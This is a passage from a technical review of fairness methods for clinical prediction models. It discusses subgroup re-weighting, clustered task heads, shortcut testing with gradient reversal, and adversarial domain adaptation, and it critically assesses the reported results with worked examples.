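4. It changes each w_g to w_g − β · [z_g · (r_g − r̄) + γ · w_g], where r̄ is the weighted average progress, β is the step size and γ is a small decay that pulls w_g back towards 0.

Suppose two subgroups start with equal weights. The loss falls from 0.60 to 0.54 in the first and from 0.60 to 0.59 in the second. Their progress is 0.105 and 0.017, averaging 0.061. With a step size of 1 and no decay, w becomes −0.022 for the faster subgroup and +0.022 for the slower one, and the weights become 0.489 and 0.511. Li and colleagues used step sizes of about 0.1, which would give weights of 0.499 and 0.501. At that step size, the weights move far only if one subgroup lags for many rounds.

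Even then, unlike worst-group training, FERI does not give the most influence to the subgroup with the highest loss. The slope of log L is the slope of L divided by L, so each subgroup's weight is in effect divided by its loss. In the next round of the example, this gives 0.489 / 0.54 for the faster subgroup and 0.511 / 0.59 for the slower one, or about 51% and 49% of the total. The slower subgroup's errors therefore count slightly less, even though its weight is larger. Two subgroups with losses of 0.40 and 0.60 that both improve by 10% a round would keep equal weights indefinitely, and one loss would stay 50% higher than the other.

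The subgroup whose loss falls more slowly may be the larger one. The comparison network gave every subgroup equal weight, so children made up about 10% of the patients but accounted for half of the training objective. Li and colleagues expected the children's loss to fall quickly in that network while the adults' loss stalled. If that happens, FERI shifts weight towards adults.

### How much FERI narrowed the gaps

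Li and colleagues report that FERI reduced the demographic parity gap by sex by 71.74%, from 0.0046 to 0.0013. The percentage is large mainly because the initial gap was very small. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the model would flag about five more people in one group than in the other without FERI, and about one more with it. Across five splits of the data, the standard deviation of the gap was 0.0037 without FERI and 0.0017 with it, about as large as the gap itself. In one split, the gap rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005 with FERI.

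The other results are easier to judge against the differences in graft failure rates between patient groups. A perfect predictor would flag exactly the patients whose grafts fail, so its demographic parity gap would equal the difference in failure rates.

| Attribute | Largest difference in failure rates | Demographic parity gap, equal weights | Demographic parity gap, FERI | Equalized odds gap, equal weights | Equalized odds gap, FERI |
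|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Age group | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.191 | 0.171 |

Demographic parity is a reasonable target for sex, since grafts failed in 41.8% of men and 42.0% of women. It does not suit age or race, because grafts failed in 43% of adults and 34% of children, and in 45% of Black patients and 33% of Asian patients. A perfect predictor would have an age gap of 0.088 and would therefore look less fair than either network. FERI's smaller gap is further from the true difference between adults and children. The recorded failure rates may partly reflect unequal care, but making the flags equal would hide the difference in failure rates from doctors without changing it.

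Equalized odds is the better test here because it compares patients who had the same outcome. Li and colleagues measure the gap by adding the largest difference in true positive rates to the largest difference in false positive rates. The gap for age fell by 40% on average and fell in all five splits, which makes it FERI's most convincing result. The gap for race was the largest, but it fell by only 10% on average. Nearly two-thirds of that reduction came from a single split, and in three of the other four the gap fell by about 0.003 or less.

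The AUROC stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup and close to that of the comparison network. If ranking within subgroups hardly changed, FERI probably narrowed the error-rate gaps mostly by shifting scores relative to the threshold. Developers might achieve much of the same narrowing by changing the thresholds of a finished network. Both networks had separate heads, so the experiment tested only the weighting. It doesn't show whether separate heads help or how pooled, shared and separate designs compare.

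Dynamic re-weighting, an earlier method from the research group that developed FERI, also assigns one task to each subgroup. During training, it balances the tasks by repeatedly modifying their gradients, the slopes used to adjust the network. In a test on predicting death from sepsis, it reduced the disparity between subgroups by 98% and lost less than 4% of prediction accuracy. As with FERI's 71.74%, how much this reduction matters to patients depends on the size of the original gap. The review *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* lists a later use of dynamic re-weighting, for risks after liver transplantation, that reduced disparities across all the sensitive attributes and maintained accuracy. Another method, QP-Net, combines subgroup losses with a step that aligns the groups' representations.

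### Groups found by clustering

Developers can also define tasks by groups learned from the data instead of a recorded category. *Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction* (Yuan, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this with FAIR-MTL, a method designed for spinal surgery. A small network first compresses each patient's age and sex into a short code. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the codes into clusters of similar patients, and each cluster gets its own head on a shared encoder. To stop large clusters from dominating, the method weights patients by the inverse of their cluster's size. With clusters of 1,500 and 500, for instance, a patient in the smaller cluster counts three times as much, so the two clusters have equal influence overall.

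Yuan and colleagues tested FAIR-MTL on 2,059 patients with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, whose vertebrae had been fused. The network predicted whether a patient would have no complications, one, two, or at least three. The researchers compared it with an ordinary neural network and three other standard methods. FAIR-MTL reduced the equalized odds gap by age from 0.444 in the ordinary network to 0.148, and the gap by sex from 0.138 to 0.094. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a slightly smaller gap by sex (0.087). FAIR-MTL's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary network.

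The accuracies by subgroup look a lot like levelling down:

| Subgroup | Ordinary network | FAIR-MTL |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Men | 83.2% | 74.5% |
| Age 0–18 | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| Age 19–35 | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| Age 36–50 | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Age 51 and over | 76.3% | 74.4% |

Every age group did worse with FAIR-MTL, and the gap narrowed because the better-served groups lost the most. Women gained 1.4 percentage points while men lost 8.7. The test set had only 420 patients, so the figures for individual groups are uncertain, but they offer little evidence that FAIR-MTL helped the worse-served patients in this dataset.

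The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time. Without the shared encoder, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.80, which supports the argument that small groups benefit from learning together. Their figures do not support their conclusion that removing any component widened the gaps. Without the inverse weighting, the gaps by sex shrank, although the equalized odds gap by age rose to 0.397. Without the shared encoder, three of the four reported gaps were more than a third smaller than in the full design, and the fourth, the equalized odds gap by sex, hardly changed. But the figures for age and sex in that version are identical, which may be a copying error.

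FAIR-MTL did better on a second dataset, of surgical patients in South Korea, where Yuan and colleagues used it to predict death after surgery. Because the outcome was different, this was a new application of the method, not a test of the first model at another hospital. The AUROC was higher than the ordinary network's in every age group, including the over-75s (0.87 compared with 0.81). The demographic parity gap by age fell from 0.281 to 0.014, but it is doubtful that this is an improvement, because deaths after surgery are more common in older people.

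### Penalising only the lagging group

*FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty intended to rule out levelling down. For each task, the reference is the highest true positive rate of any subgroup, and the penalty is the squared shortfall of the subgroup furthest below it. For false positive rates, the reference is the lowest rate, and the penalty is the squared excess of the subgroup furthest above it. If two subgroups have true positive rates of 90% and 80%, the shortfall is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.01.

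The protection depends on whether the software holds the reference fixed at 90% while it adjusts the network. If it does, only an improvement in the second subgroup reduces the penalty. If the reference can move, the penalty equals the ordinary squared gap between the best and worst subgroups, and lowering the first subgroup's performance to 80% removes the penalty. Even with a fixed reference, a change to the shared encoder can accidentally worsen performance for the better-served subgroup.

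Hu and colleagues tested FairMT on photographs of faces and on online comments, not on clinical data. The tasks were different outputs, such as 29 facial attributes, rather than different groups of people. On the photographs, FairMT had an average accuracy of 88.4% and an equalized odds gap by age of 3.4 percentage points. MGDA, a multi-task method designed to find changes that improve all tasks at once, had an accuracy of 87.7% and a gap of 11.4 points. A method built only for fairness narrowed the gap to 6.8 points, but its accuracy was 76.4%. These results suggest that a fairness gap can be narrowed without reducing accuracy, although face photographs are far more plentiful than records of rare complications.

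Papers on fair multi-task learning may also use "fair" in a different sense. In the hospital experiments by Ding and colleagues, the tasks were outcomes such as death and length of stay, and the fairness measure compared predictions between tasks rather than between patient groups. The measure excludes differences below a tolerance, which developers often derive from each model's own representation. The choice of tolerance can change how methods rank. When the researchers applied one tolerance to all seven methods on a set of intensive-care records, the method that had ranked last came first.

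### Several attributes at once

Each FERI network balances only one of sex, age and race. Reducing unfairness across one attribute can increase it across another. Wang and Yang (2025) demonstrated this in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* using logistic regression, a simple model that computes risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. They first trained the model for accuracy alone, then trained it further with one penalty to reduce differences in true and false positive rates and another to discourage large changes in performance. This reuse of a trained model is a form of transfer learning.

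One of their datasets held 10,673 records from an addiction treatment provider, and the model predicted which patients would not complete treatment. Each gap below is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Further training | AUROC | Sensitivity | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 80.9% | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| For race | 0.863 | 79.8% | 0.023 | 0.061 |
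| For sex | 0.859 | 79.0% | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| For both together | 0.861 | 76.5% | 0.027 | 0.035 |

Training for one attribute slightly widened the gap for the other, but training for both attributes narrowed both gaps. The AUROC hardly changed, but the model missed about four more of every 100 patients who would leave treatment early. Wang and Yang also tested two established methods on both attributes together. Adversarial debiasing kept the AUROC at 0.862 but left larger gaps (0.040 by race and 0.046 by sex). A method that enforces equalized odds by repeatedly changing the penalty for errors had slightly smaller gaps (0.026 and 0.032), but its AUROC fell to 0.827.

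Wang and Yang also tried correcting the attributes one after the other. In the addiction data, whichever attribute they corrected first ended up with the smaller gap. Results for 9,349 sepsis patients are less clear, because the paper gives two sets of figures for simultaneous training. The gap by sex, originally 0.035, is 0.031 in one set and 0.020 in the other. The model has no shared encoder, so deep networks may behave differently.

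Simple reweighting of patients has the same side effect. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, reweighting by neighbourhood deprivation made the models less fair across racial groups. Reweighting by language created a disparity where there had been almost none, moving the ratio of true positive rates between language groups from 0.91 to 1.35, where 1 means equal rates.

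Fairness on each attribute separately also does not guarantee fairness for groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% for white men and Black women and 70% for white women and Black men, with equal numbers of ill patients in all four groups. Sensitivity is then 80% for men, women, white patients and Black patients, so checking one attribute at a time would find no gap.

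### Subgroup routers and shared experts

A separate head for every combination of attributes would leave some heads with very few patients to train on. A mixture of experts shares more of the network. It contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each part of an image. In dMoE, a design from 2025, all patients share the experts but each subgroup has its own router, so a small subgroup only needs enough data to train its router.

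In *DuetMoE*, Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) extended this design and compared it with earlier ones. In one experiment, networks outlined the area to irradiate on CT scans of 275 patients with prostate cancer, grouped by tumour stage from T1 to T4. The researchers scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap with the doctor's outline and 1 for a perfect match. With a single router for all patients, the average score was 0.608 overall and 0.492 for the 11 patients at stage T1. With a separate router for each stage, the overall average rose to 0.650 and the T1 average to 0.718. Scores for the other three stages also improved.

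Routing by race had a much smaller effect. On 2,000 retinal test images, it raised the score for outlining the optic cup, a structure that doctors examine for glaucoma, from 0.842 to 0.851 in Black patients and from 0.857 to 0.866 in white patients. The score for Asian patients, the smallest group, went from 0.845 to 0.844. The effect was probably smaller because tumour stage helps determine which area doctors treat, whereas race provides little information about the shape of the optic cup. Subgroup-specific parts may therefore be most useful when the attribute carries clinical information that the image lacks.

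Tian and colleagues also looked at differences within subgroups, which averages conceal. Their variant DuetMoE+ gives more weight to patients with high losses in each subgroup. For small values of a setting ρ, this is roughly the same as minimising

average loss + √(2ρ) · standard deviation of the loss

With ρ = 0.02, two subgroups with an average loss of 0.30 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20 would count as having losses of 0.31 and 0.34. Training then gives more weight to the subgroup whose losses vary more between patients. In the retina test, the average score for the worst-served tenth of patients was higher than with dMoE by 8.4 percentage points among Black patients, 6.5 among Asian patients and 1.4 among white patients.

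DuetMoE uses each patient's clinical record to guide the router and the experts. In a second radiotherapy test, it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served of three hospitals to 0.061, from 0.088 with the best earlier model. On prostate MRI scans, it had a higher overall detection score than the same earlier model (0.623 against 0.617) but did worse at the lowest-scoring hospital (0.457 against 0.484). That hospital had 71 test patients, so the uncertainty in its score is far larger than the difference between the models there.

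### Needing the attribute at prediction time

A fairness penalty requires the sensitive attribute only during training, unless developers also use the attribute as an input. A network with subgroup heads or routers requires it for every new patient, to select the head or router. This also applies to FAIR-MTL, which assigns patients to clusters by age and sex. Clustering only converts these attributes into another label, although Yuan and colleagues present the method as avoiding explicit sensitive attributes in training.

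Hospital records often lack race or ethnicity, or contain a clerk's guess. If the attribute is missing, the software can fall back on a head trained on everyone, or it can average the subgroup heads:

score = Σ_g P(g | x) · h_g(f(x))

Here P(g | x) is the probability that a patient with data x belongs to subgroup g. If two heads give risks of 30% and 50% and both subgroups are equally likely, the score is 40%. The average is calibrated if the heads and the probabilities are. But to compute the probabilities, the hospital has to infer a patient's race from other data. Networks can infer race from an X-ray, but patients who chose not to state theirs may object. A wrong entry is harder to handle than a missing one, because it sends the patient to the wrong head without any warning. Tian and colleagues note that nobody has yet evaluated how missing or inaccurate labels affect their networks.

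A different problem is that groups overlap. Li and colleagues trained one network for each attribute, so the same liver patient could receive three different risk estimates, and a hospital would have to decide which to use. One network with a head for every combination of sex, age group and race would need 16 heads. Their data include 6,458 transplants in Asian patients. If the attributes were unrelated, only about 250 of those would be in girls, too few to estimate their error rates reliably, let alone train a complex head.

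Some patients also belong to more than one racial category or to none of those on the form. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, argues against separate models for social groups because assigning each person rigidly to one group can misrepresent their experience. It can also encourage the false belief that differences between the groups are biological, when they come from social conditions. The objection also applies to separate heads, but less so when the groups are defined by age, which hospitals record reliably and which often affects disease directly.

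The law can also restrict such designs. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required healthcare providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. It did not ban these tools. Regulators can revise the rule, so a hospital has to check the current version before using a network whose head depends on the patient's race.

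## Multi-task learning that predicts the sensitive attribute

A network with one head per subgroup needs to know each new patient's sensitive attribute. Multi-task learning can instead train the network to predict the attribute. The network then has two heads on a shared feature extractor. The disease head estimates the risk of disease, and the attribute head estimates the patient's age, sex or race. Developers add the attribute head to change what the shared layers encode, either to reduce a disparity or to find out whether the encoding causes it. They need the recorded attribute only during training and can delete the attribute head afterwards.

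### How the attribute head changes the shared layers

During training, the software adjusts each head to lower that head's own loss. It adjusts the shared layers using the slopes of both losses, after multiplying the slope of the attribute loss by a number s, the gradient scale. If θ stands for the numbers in the shared layers and η for the step size, each update is

θ ← θ − η · (slope of disease loss + s · slope of attribute loss)

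At s = 0, the attribute head still learns but does not affect the shared layers, so the disease network is the same as in ordinary training. A positive s makes the representation encode the attribute more strongly. A negative s, known as gradient reversal, updates the shared layers to make the attribute harder to predict, while the attribute head is still trained to predict it.

Suppose raising one shared number slightly would lower the disease loss at a rate of 0.03 and the age loss at a rate of 0.5. With s = 0, the combined slope is −0.03, so the software raises the number. With s = 0.1, the slope is −0.03 − 0.05 = −0.08, and the number rises more than twice as fast. With s = −0.1, the slope is −0.03 + 0.05 = 0.02, so the software lowers the number, making the disease prediction slightly worse to hide age. Adversarial training, a common tool in domain adaptation, builds on this opposition,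 in which the head is trained to predict age and the shared layers are trained to hide it.

### Measuring encoding

The attribute head's own error is a poor measure of how strongly the representation encodes the attribute. Under gradient reversal, the head may predict badly only because the representation keeps changing, and a new head could still recover the attribute. Researchers therefore freeze the extractor after training and fit a new head to its representation, as Yang and colleagues did to measure how strongly CheXzero encodes race and sex. They measure encoding by the new head's AUROC for a binary attribute and usually by its average error in years for age, where a larger error means less encoding.

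Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found the range of this measure on the NIH chest X-rays. Guessing the average age for every patient gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. They then froze an ordinary network for detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and trained a new head to predict age from its representation. The head's error was 11.9 years, so its improvement over guessing the average was just under a quarter of the age-only network's.

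The result can depend on the type of head. Brown and colleagues used a linear head, which takes a weighted sum of the representation, and found that extra layers made no material difference. But extra layers can matter a great deal after a method has removed the linear information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the linear information about sex and race, and a more flexible head could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91.

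### Shortcut testing

Encoding shows that a network could use an attribute. To find out whether the encoding affects fairness, Brown and colleagues varied it deliberately, in a procedure they call shortcut testing:

1. Train many networks for the same disease with different gradient scales. Brown and colleagues used 25 values between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained five networks at each, 125 in total.
2. Freeze each network and measure its encoding with a new head.
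3. Measure each network's fairness gap on test patients.
4. Discard networks whose AUROC for the disease is below a minimum, which was 0.80 for effusion. Across the rest, compute the rank correlation between encoding and the gap, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the two are unrelated.

If the gap depends on age information, it should change as the encoding of age changes; otherwise, it should stay roughly the same.

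The researchers avoided dividing patients into age bands by fitting one logistic curve for how the chance of a flag changes with age among patients with effusion, and another among patients without it. The gap is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring direction, and 0 means that error rates do not rise or fall with age. A value of 0.01 means that the odds of a flag change by about 10.5% per decade of age, and a value of 0.0384 means they change by 47%. If sensitivity is 70% at one age, a 47% rise in the odds brings it only to 77% ten years later.

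Patients with effusion in the NIH data were on average about three years older than those without it. The researchers strengthened the link between age and effusion in one version of the data by removing mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In another version, they removed patients so that the two groups' average ages matched.

| Data | Mean age with effusion | Mean age without | AUROC at s = 0 | Gap by age at s = 0 | Correlation of age error with gap |
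|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Link strengthened | 55.8 | 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

Encoding is measured by the error in predicted age, so a larger error means that a network encoded age less. Networks with larger errors tended to have smaller gaps, and these negative correlations are evidence of a shortcut. The relationship was weak in the original data, strong when age was more predictive of effusion, and absent when age was not predictive.

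How well a network encoded age did not by itself predict its fairness. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, those trained on the balanced data had an average gap of 0.0016, and those trained on the strengthened data had an average gap of 0.0384, 24 times as large. Age predicted the disease only in the strengthened data.

Results differed for two other labels in the original data. The fairness gap for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, did not depend on how strongly a network encoded age. For a general "abnormal" label, networks that encoded age more strongly were significantly fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that those networks were using age too little. Gradient reversal would probably have widened the gap for the "abnormal" label, so a developer who removed age information as a precaution could have made the network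 less fair.

### Race in heart X-rays and age in acne

Brown and colleagues also tested whether race encoding affected the detection of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in Black and white patients in CheXpert. They measured race encoding by AUROC, with higher values meaning more encoding, and the fairness gap by equalized odds. The correlation between the two was 0.469, which is evidence of a shortcut because networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair. In these data, 19.8% of X-rays from Black patients and 11.5% of those from white patients had the cardiomegaly label, so race carried some information about the label. However, some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, which suggests that the ordinary network did not need to use that information the way it did.

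The acne experiment used 12,027 cases from remote dermatology clinics in California and Hawaii. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients. These are the usual signs of an age shortcut, but the correlation between age error and the gap was only −0.177 and not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. For instance, acne may look different in older patients or have less reliable labels, and removing age information would not fix either problem.

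The results for acne and effusion differ less than their significance tests make it seem, because the correlations of −0.177 and −0.224 are close but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Each data point is a network, not a patient, so developers can make a weak relationship significant by training more networks. With 200 networks, a correlation of −0.177 would have been significant (p ≈ 0.01). Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects whether a shortcut is statistically present but does not measure how much harm it does. A non-significant result is also unreliable if the gradient scales barely change the encoding or if some subgroups are small.

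The test raised few false alarms in simulations. The researchers added a red or green square to images of handwritten digits and varied how well the colour predicted the answer. The test detected the shortcut in all 50 runs when the link was strong and raised an alarm in 3 of 50 when it was weak, about the number expected by chance. Real X-rays are harder to test because age affects both the anatomy in the image and the risk of disease.

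### A definition that depends on the user

A shortcut usually means a correlation that does not reflect the disease and may not hold in other settings. That definition is hard to apply to age, which is a real risk factor for many diseases. Brown and colleagues instead define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. This is practical because developers do not need to settle how age and effusion are causally related before they test a network.

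It also means that two users can reach opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose gradient reversal halves the gap and lowers the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.86. A hospital that would accept a loss of 0.03 would call the network's use of age a shortcut, while one that would accept only 0.01 would call it legitimate. The hospitals differ only in how much accuracy they would give up for fairness, not in how they think the network works.

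The verdict also depends on which patients the developers use to measure accuracy. Strengthening the link between age and effusion raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.901, and a user who considered that gain large would have to excuse the clearest shortcut in the study. But the same networks did worse on test data without the strengthened link. The definition therefore works only if developers measure accuracy on patients like those the hospital will treat, so they still need to know whether the correlation holds there.

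Even a medically sound use of age can look like a shortcut. Suppose a disease affects 10% of older patients and 1% of younger ones, and a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by 20 in both groups. A patient with the shadow then has a 69% risk of disease if older and 17% if younger. At a threshold of 50%, a network that predicts these risks correctly flags the older patient but not the younger one, so its sensitivity differs by age. Hiding age from the network would narrow that gap but make its scores less accurate. A correlation between the encoding of age and a gap in error rates therefore cannot by itself show that the network uses age harmfully.

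The minimum AUROC in step 4 is meant to exclude inaccurate networks, but it was low. The ordinary effusion network scored 0.882 and the minimum was 0.80, so networks whose AUROC was up to 0.08 lower were still included. Some of these may have had small gaps because they performed worse for everyone. In the original effusion data, networks that encoded age less had slightly smaller gaps and lower accuracy, which could reflect either a shortcut or levelling down. The cardiomegaly result is more convincing because the fairer networks lost no accuracy.

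### Encoding, use and harm

A network encodes an attribute if a new head can recover it. It uses the attribute if removing that information would change its disease predictions. The use is harmful if it leaves some patients with worse decisions than they could otherwise have had. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a network can encode an attribute without using it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which studies microscope images of tissue, notes that a performance gap does not prove use either.

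Some recent audits still test whether a model's representations encode sensitive attributes. *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, on heart ultrasound, used the predictability of sex and race as a proxy for shortcut learning, though it also compared diagnostic accuracy between subgroups. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 20 detection methods, many of which look for demographic information beyond what the disease label explains. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Of the remaining ten, three to five detected sex in CheXpert representations, depending on the network.

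*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara et al., 2025) compares two networks applied to brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the sensitive attribute. It ranks brain regions by their importance to each network, then correlates the rankings. A region that ranks highly in both may indicate a shortcut, but it could also be a region that changes with both age and disease and that the diagnostic network uses properly.

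Kim and colleagues measured the encoding of patient characteristics separately from their use in classification, using 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 characteristics, they subtracted the part of the representation that the characteristic could linearly predict, retrained the classifiers for ten findings, and recorded the fall in AUROC.

| Characteristic | Encoding (AUROC) | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
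|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended very little on linear information about sex, although sex was the most strongly encoded characteristic. They depended most on information about heart failure, which was harder to recover but is closely related to what the X-rays show. The strength of the statistical association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in this dependence, so an audit could start with the characteristics most strongly associated with the disease at the hospital being audited.

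The researchers also found that AUROC differed between race groups by 0.071 on average, and that removing race left the gap at 0.070. They took this as evidence that the gap does not come from linear use of race. But the gap could hardly have changed, because subtracting each group's average representation shifts all of that group's scores by the same amount under a linear classifier. The order of patients within the group, and therefore the group's AUROC, stays the same apart from small changes when the classifier is retrained. The shift can still change error rates considerably at a shared threshold.

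Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the linear information about sex, race and age from representations of CheXpert images and measured error rates at a threshold before and after. Before erasure, ill patients under 40 were labelled "no finding" more often than ill patients in the largest age group. With the BiomedCLIP extractor, erasure cut this difference from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points and lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, it cut the difference from 13.6 to 10.1 points and lowered the AUROC by about 0.01. The gap may have narrowed less with RAD-DINO because a flexible head could still recover more age information from it (AUROC 0.69) than from BiomedCLIP (0.56). But each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the BiomedCLIP classifier, which had missed illness in patients over 80 less often than in the largest age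 group, missed it more often after erasure.

Reducing the gap between groups can even require a network to encode the sensitive attribute more strongly. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that the more strongly they pushed networks towards demographic parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the networks' internal state. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a network has to treat the groups differently to flag an equal share of each, and it can do that by recognising who belongs to which group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this would often be unlawful in the United States, even if the network never receives race or gender as an input.

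Ordinary networks may nevertheless encode more about the sensitive attribute than they need. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained CheXpert classifiers for cardiomegaly and for edema (fluid in the lungs) after removing half of the women with each condition. The ordinary networks encoded sex with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers made the representations of women and men similar within the ill and healthy groups, the AUROC for sex fell to about 0.6 and the AUROC for disease fell by only 0.01. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema, but the difference in positive predictive value rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The researchers recommend reducing encoding to the lowest level that allows accurate and fair predictions, which is seldom zero when a disease is more common in one group.

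### The attribute head as a remedy

Shortcut testing produces a set of trained networks, from which developers can choose a fairer one. In the effusion data with the strengthened age link, gradient reversal roughly halved the fairness gap with a slight loss of AUROC. Balancing the training data, where possible, worked better. The gap was much smaller than in the original data, and accuracy was the same.

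Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, compared ordinary training with two kinds of multi-task head, one that strengthens the network's encoding of the sensitive attribute and one that weakens it. They used 35,884 images of skin lesions and built training sets with controlled proportions of men and women. Both heads narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly from women, but neither helped much when most patients were men. Similar results from opposite interventions suggest that the benefit did not come only from hiding the attribute and that the extra task itself had some benefit, perhaps by discouraging the network from fitting patterns found in only a few images. The models performed best on younger patients whatever the mix of ages in training, and neither head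 changed that.

Combining remedies makes their effects hard to separate. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* added a sex-prediction head with gradient reversal to a pneumonia detector, and also filled every training batch with equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. Balanced data alone removed most of the gap for effusion, so comparing this detector with one trained without either remedy cannot isolate the effect of the sex head.

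Encoding also carries a risk of misuse, so Brown and colleagues advise developers to delete the attribute head before a hospital uses the network. Deletion removes a ready-made predictor of age or race, but the information remains in the representation for anyone who trains a new head. Encoding seems to be largely separate from the privacy risk that an attacker could tell whether a patient's images were in the training data. In CheXpert, Askari and Golnari found practically no association between the two, and erasing the linear information about sex, race and age did not reduce the privacy risk.

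## Domain adaptation between patient groups

Gradient reversal, which Brown and colleagues used to vary how strongly a network encodes age, comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to make models trained on one kind of data work on another. For example, a hospital might have thousands of X-rays with diagnoses (the source domain) and want its network to work at a second hospital with different scanners (the target domain). If the second hospital's images have no diagnoses, ordinary supervised training cannot use them. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a way to use both sets. The network learns to diagnose from the labelled images, while a second head learns to predict which hospital each image came from. Reversing the second head's gradient trains the shared layers to remove the information that distinguishes the hospitals. If the shared layers then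 represent images from both hospitals similarly, the disease head is more likely to work at the second.

To apply this to fairness, developers treat subgroups, such as women and men, as the domains in place of the two hospitals. Unlike in the hospital example, developers usually have diagnoses for both subgroups, so they can choose whether to make the subgroups look alike overall or only within each diagnosis. The two options lead to different fairness criteria, and the first has a drawback that more data cannot remove.

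### Making two groups look alike

The adversarial method is known as DANN, after *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a feature extractor f, a disease head h and an adversary a, which tries to predict a patient's subgroup from the representation. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, write the usual objective in this form:

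minimise over f and h, maximise over a: L_disease(h(f(x))) − λ · L_group(a(f(x)))

The extractor works against the adversary through gradient reversal, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the subgroup.

The representation hides the subgroup completely when even the best adversary can only guess from the subgroup sizes. The adversary's loss is then 0.69 for two equal subgroups and 0.33 if one supplies 90% of the patients. The representations then have the same distribution in both subgroups. Because the disease head receives only the representation, its scores also have the same distribution, and any threshold flags the same share of each subgroup. DANN's optimum therefore satisfies demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, in practice, an adversary of limited capacity can enforce this only approximately.

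Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) pursues the same goal without a second network. It measures the similarity k of two patients, often as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their representations. Identical patients have a similarity of 1 and distant ones a similarity near 0. The penalty is

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 · average k between A and B

Suppose the representation is a single number, with patients at 0 and 1 in subgroup A and at 1 and 2 in subgroup B. The average similarity is 0.68 within each subgroup, counting each patient's similarity to themselves, and 0.44 between them, so the penalty is 0.49. With this measure of similarity, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the optimum again satisfies demographic parity. The scale of the representation matters because similarity falls quickly with distance, to 0.02 at a distance of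 2. If most patients are much further apart than that, small adjustments to the network hardly change the penalty.

### The cost of full invariance

When a disease is more common in one subgroup than in another, a network that flags both at the same rate must make mistakes, and Zhao and Gordon proved at least how many. For each subgroup, let p be the prevalence, q the share of patients flagged, and e the error rate, which is the share of patients who are either missed cases or false alarms.

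1. False alarms raise the flagged share above the prevalence and missed cases lower it, so q − p equals the share of false alarms minus the share of missed cases. The size of this difference cannot exceed their sum: |q − p| ≤ e.
2. The distance between the two prevalences is at most the length of a detour through the flagged shares: |p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − q_A| + |q_A − q_B| + |q_B − p_B|.
3. By step 1, the first and last terms are at most e_A and e_B. If the network flags both subgroups at the same rate, the middle term is zero, which leaves

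e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

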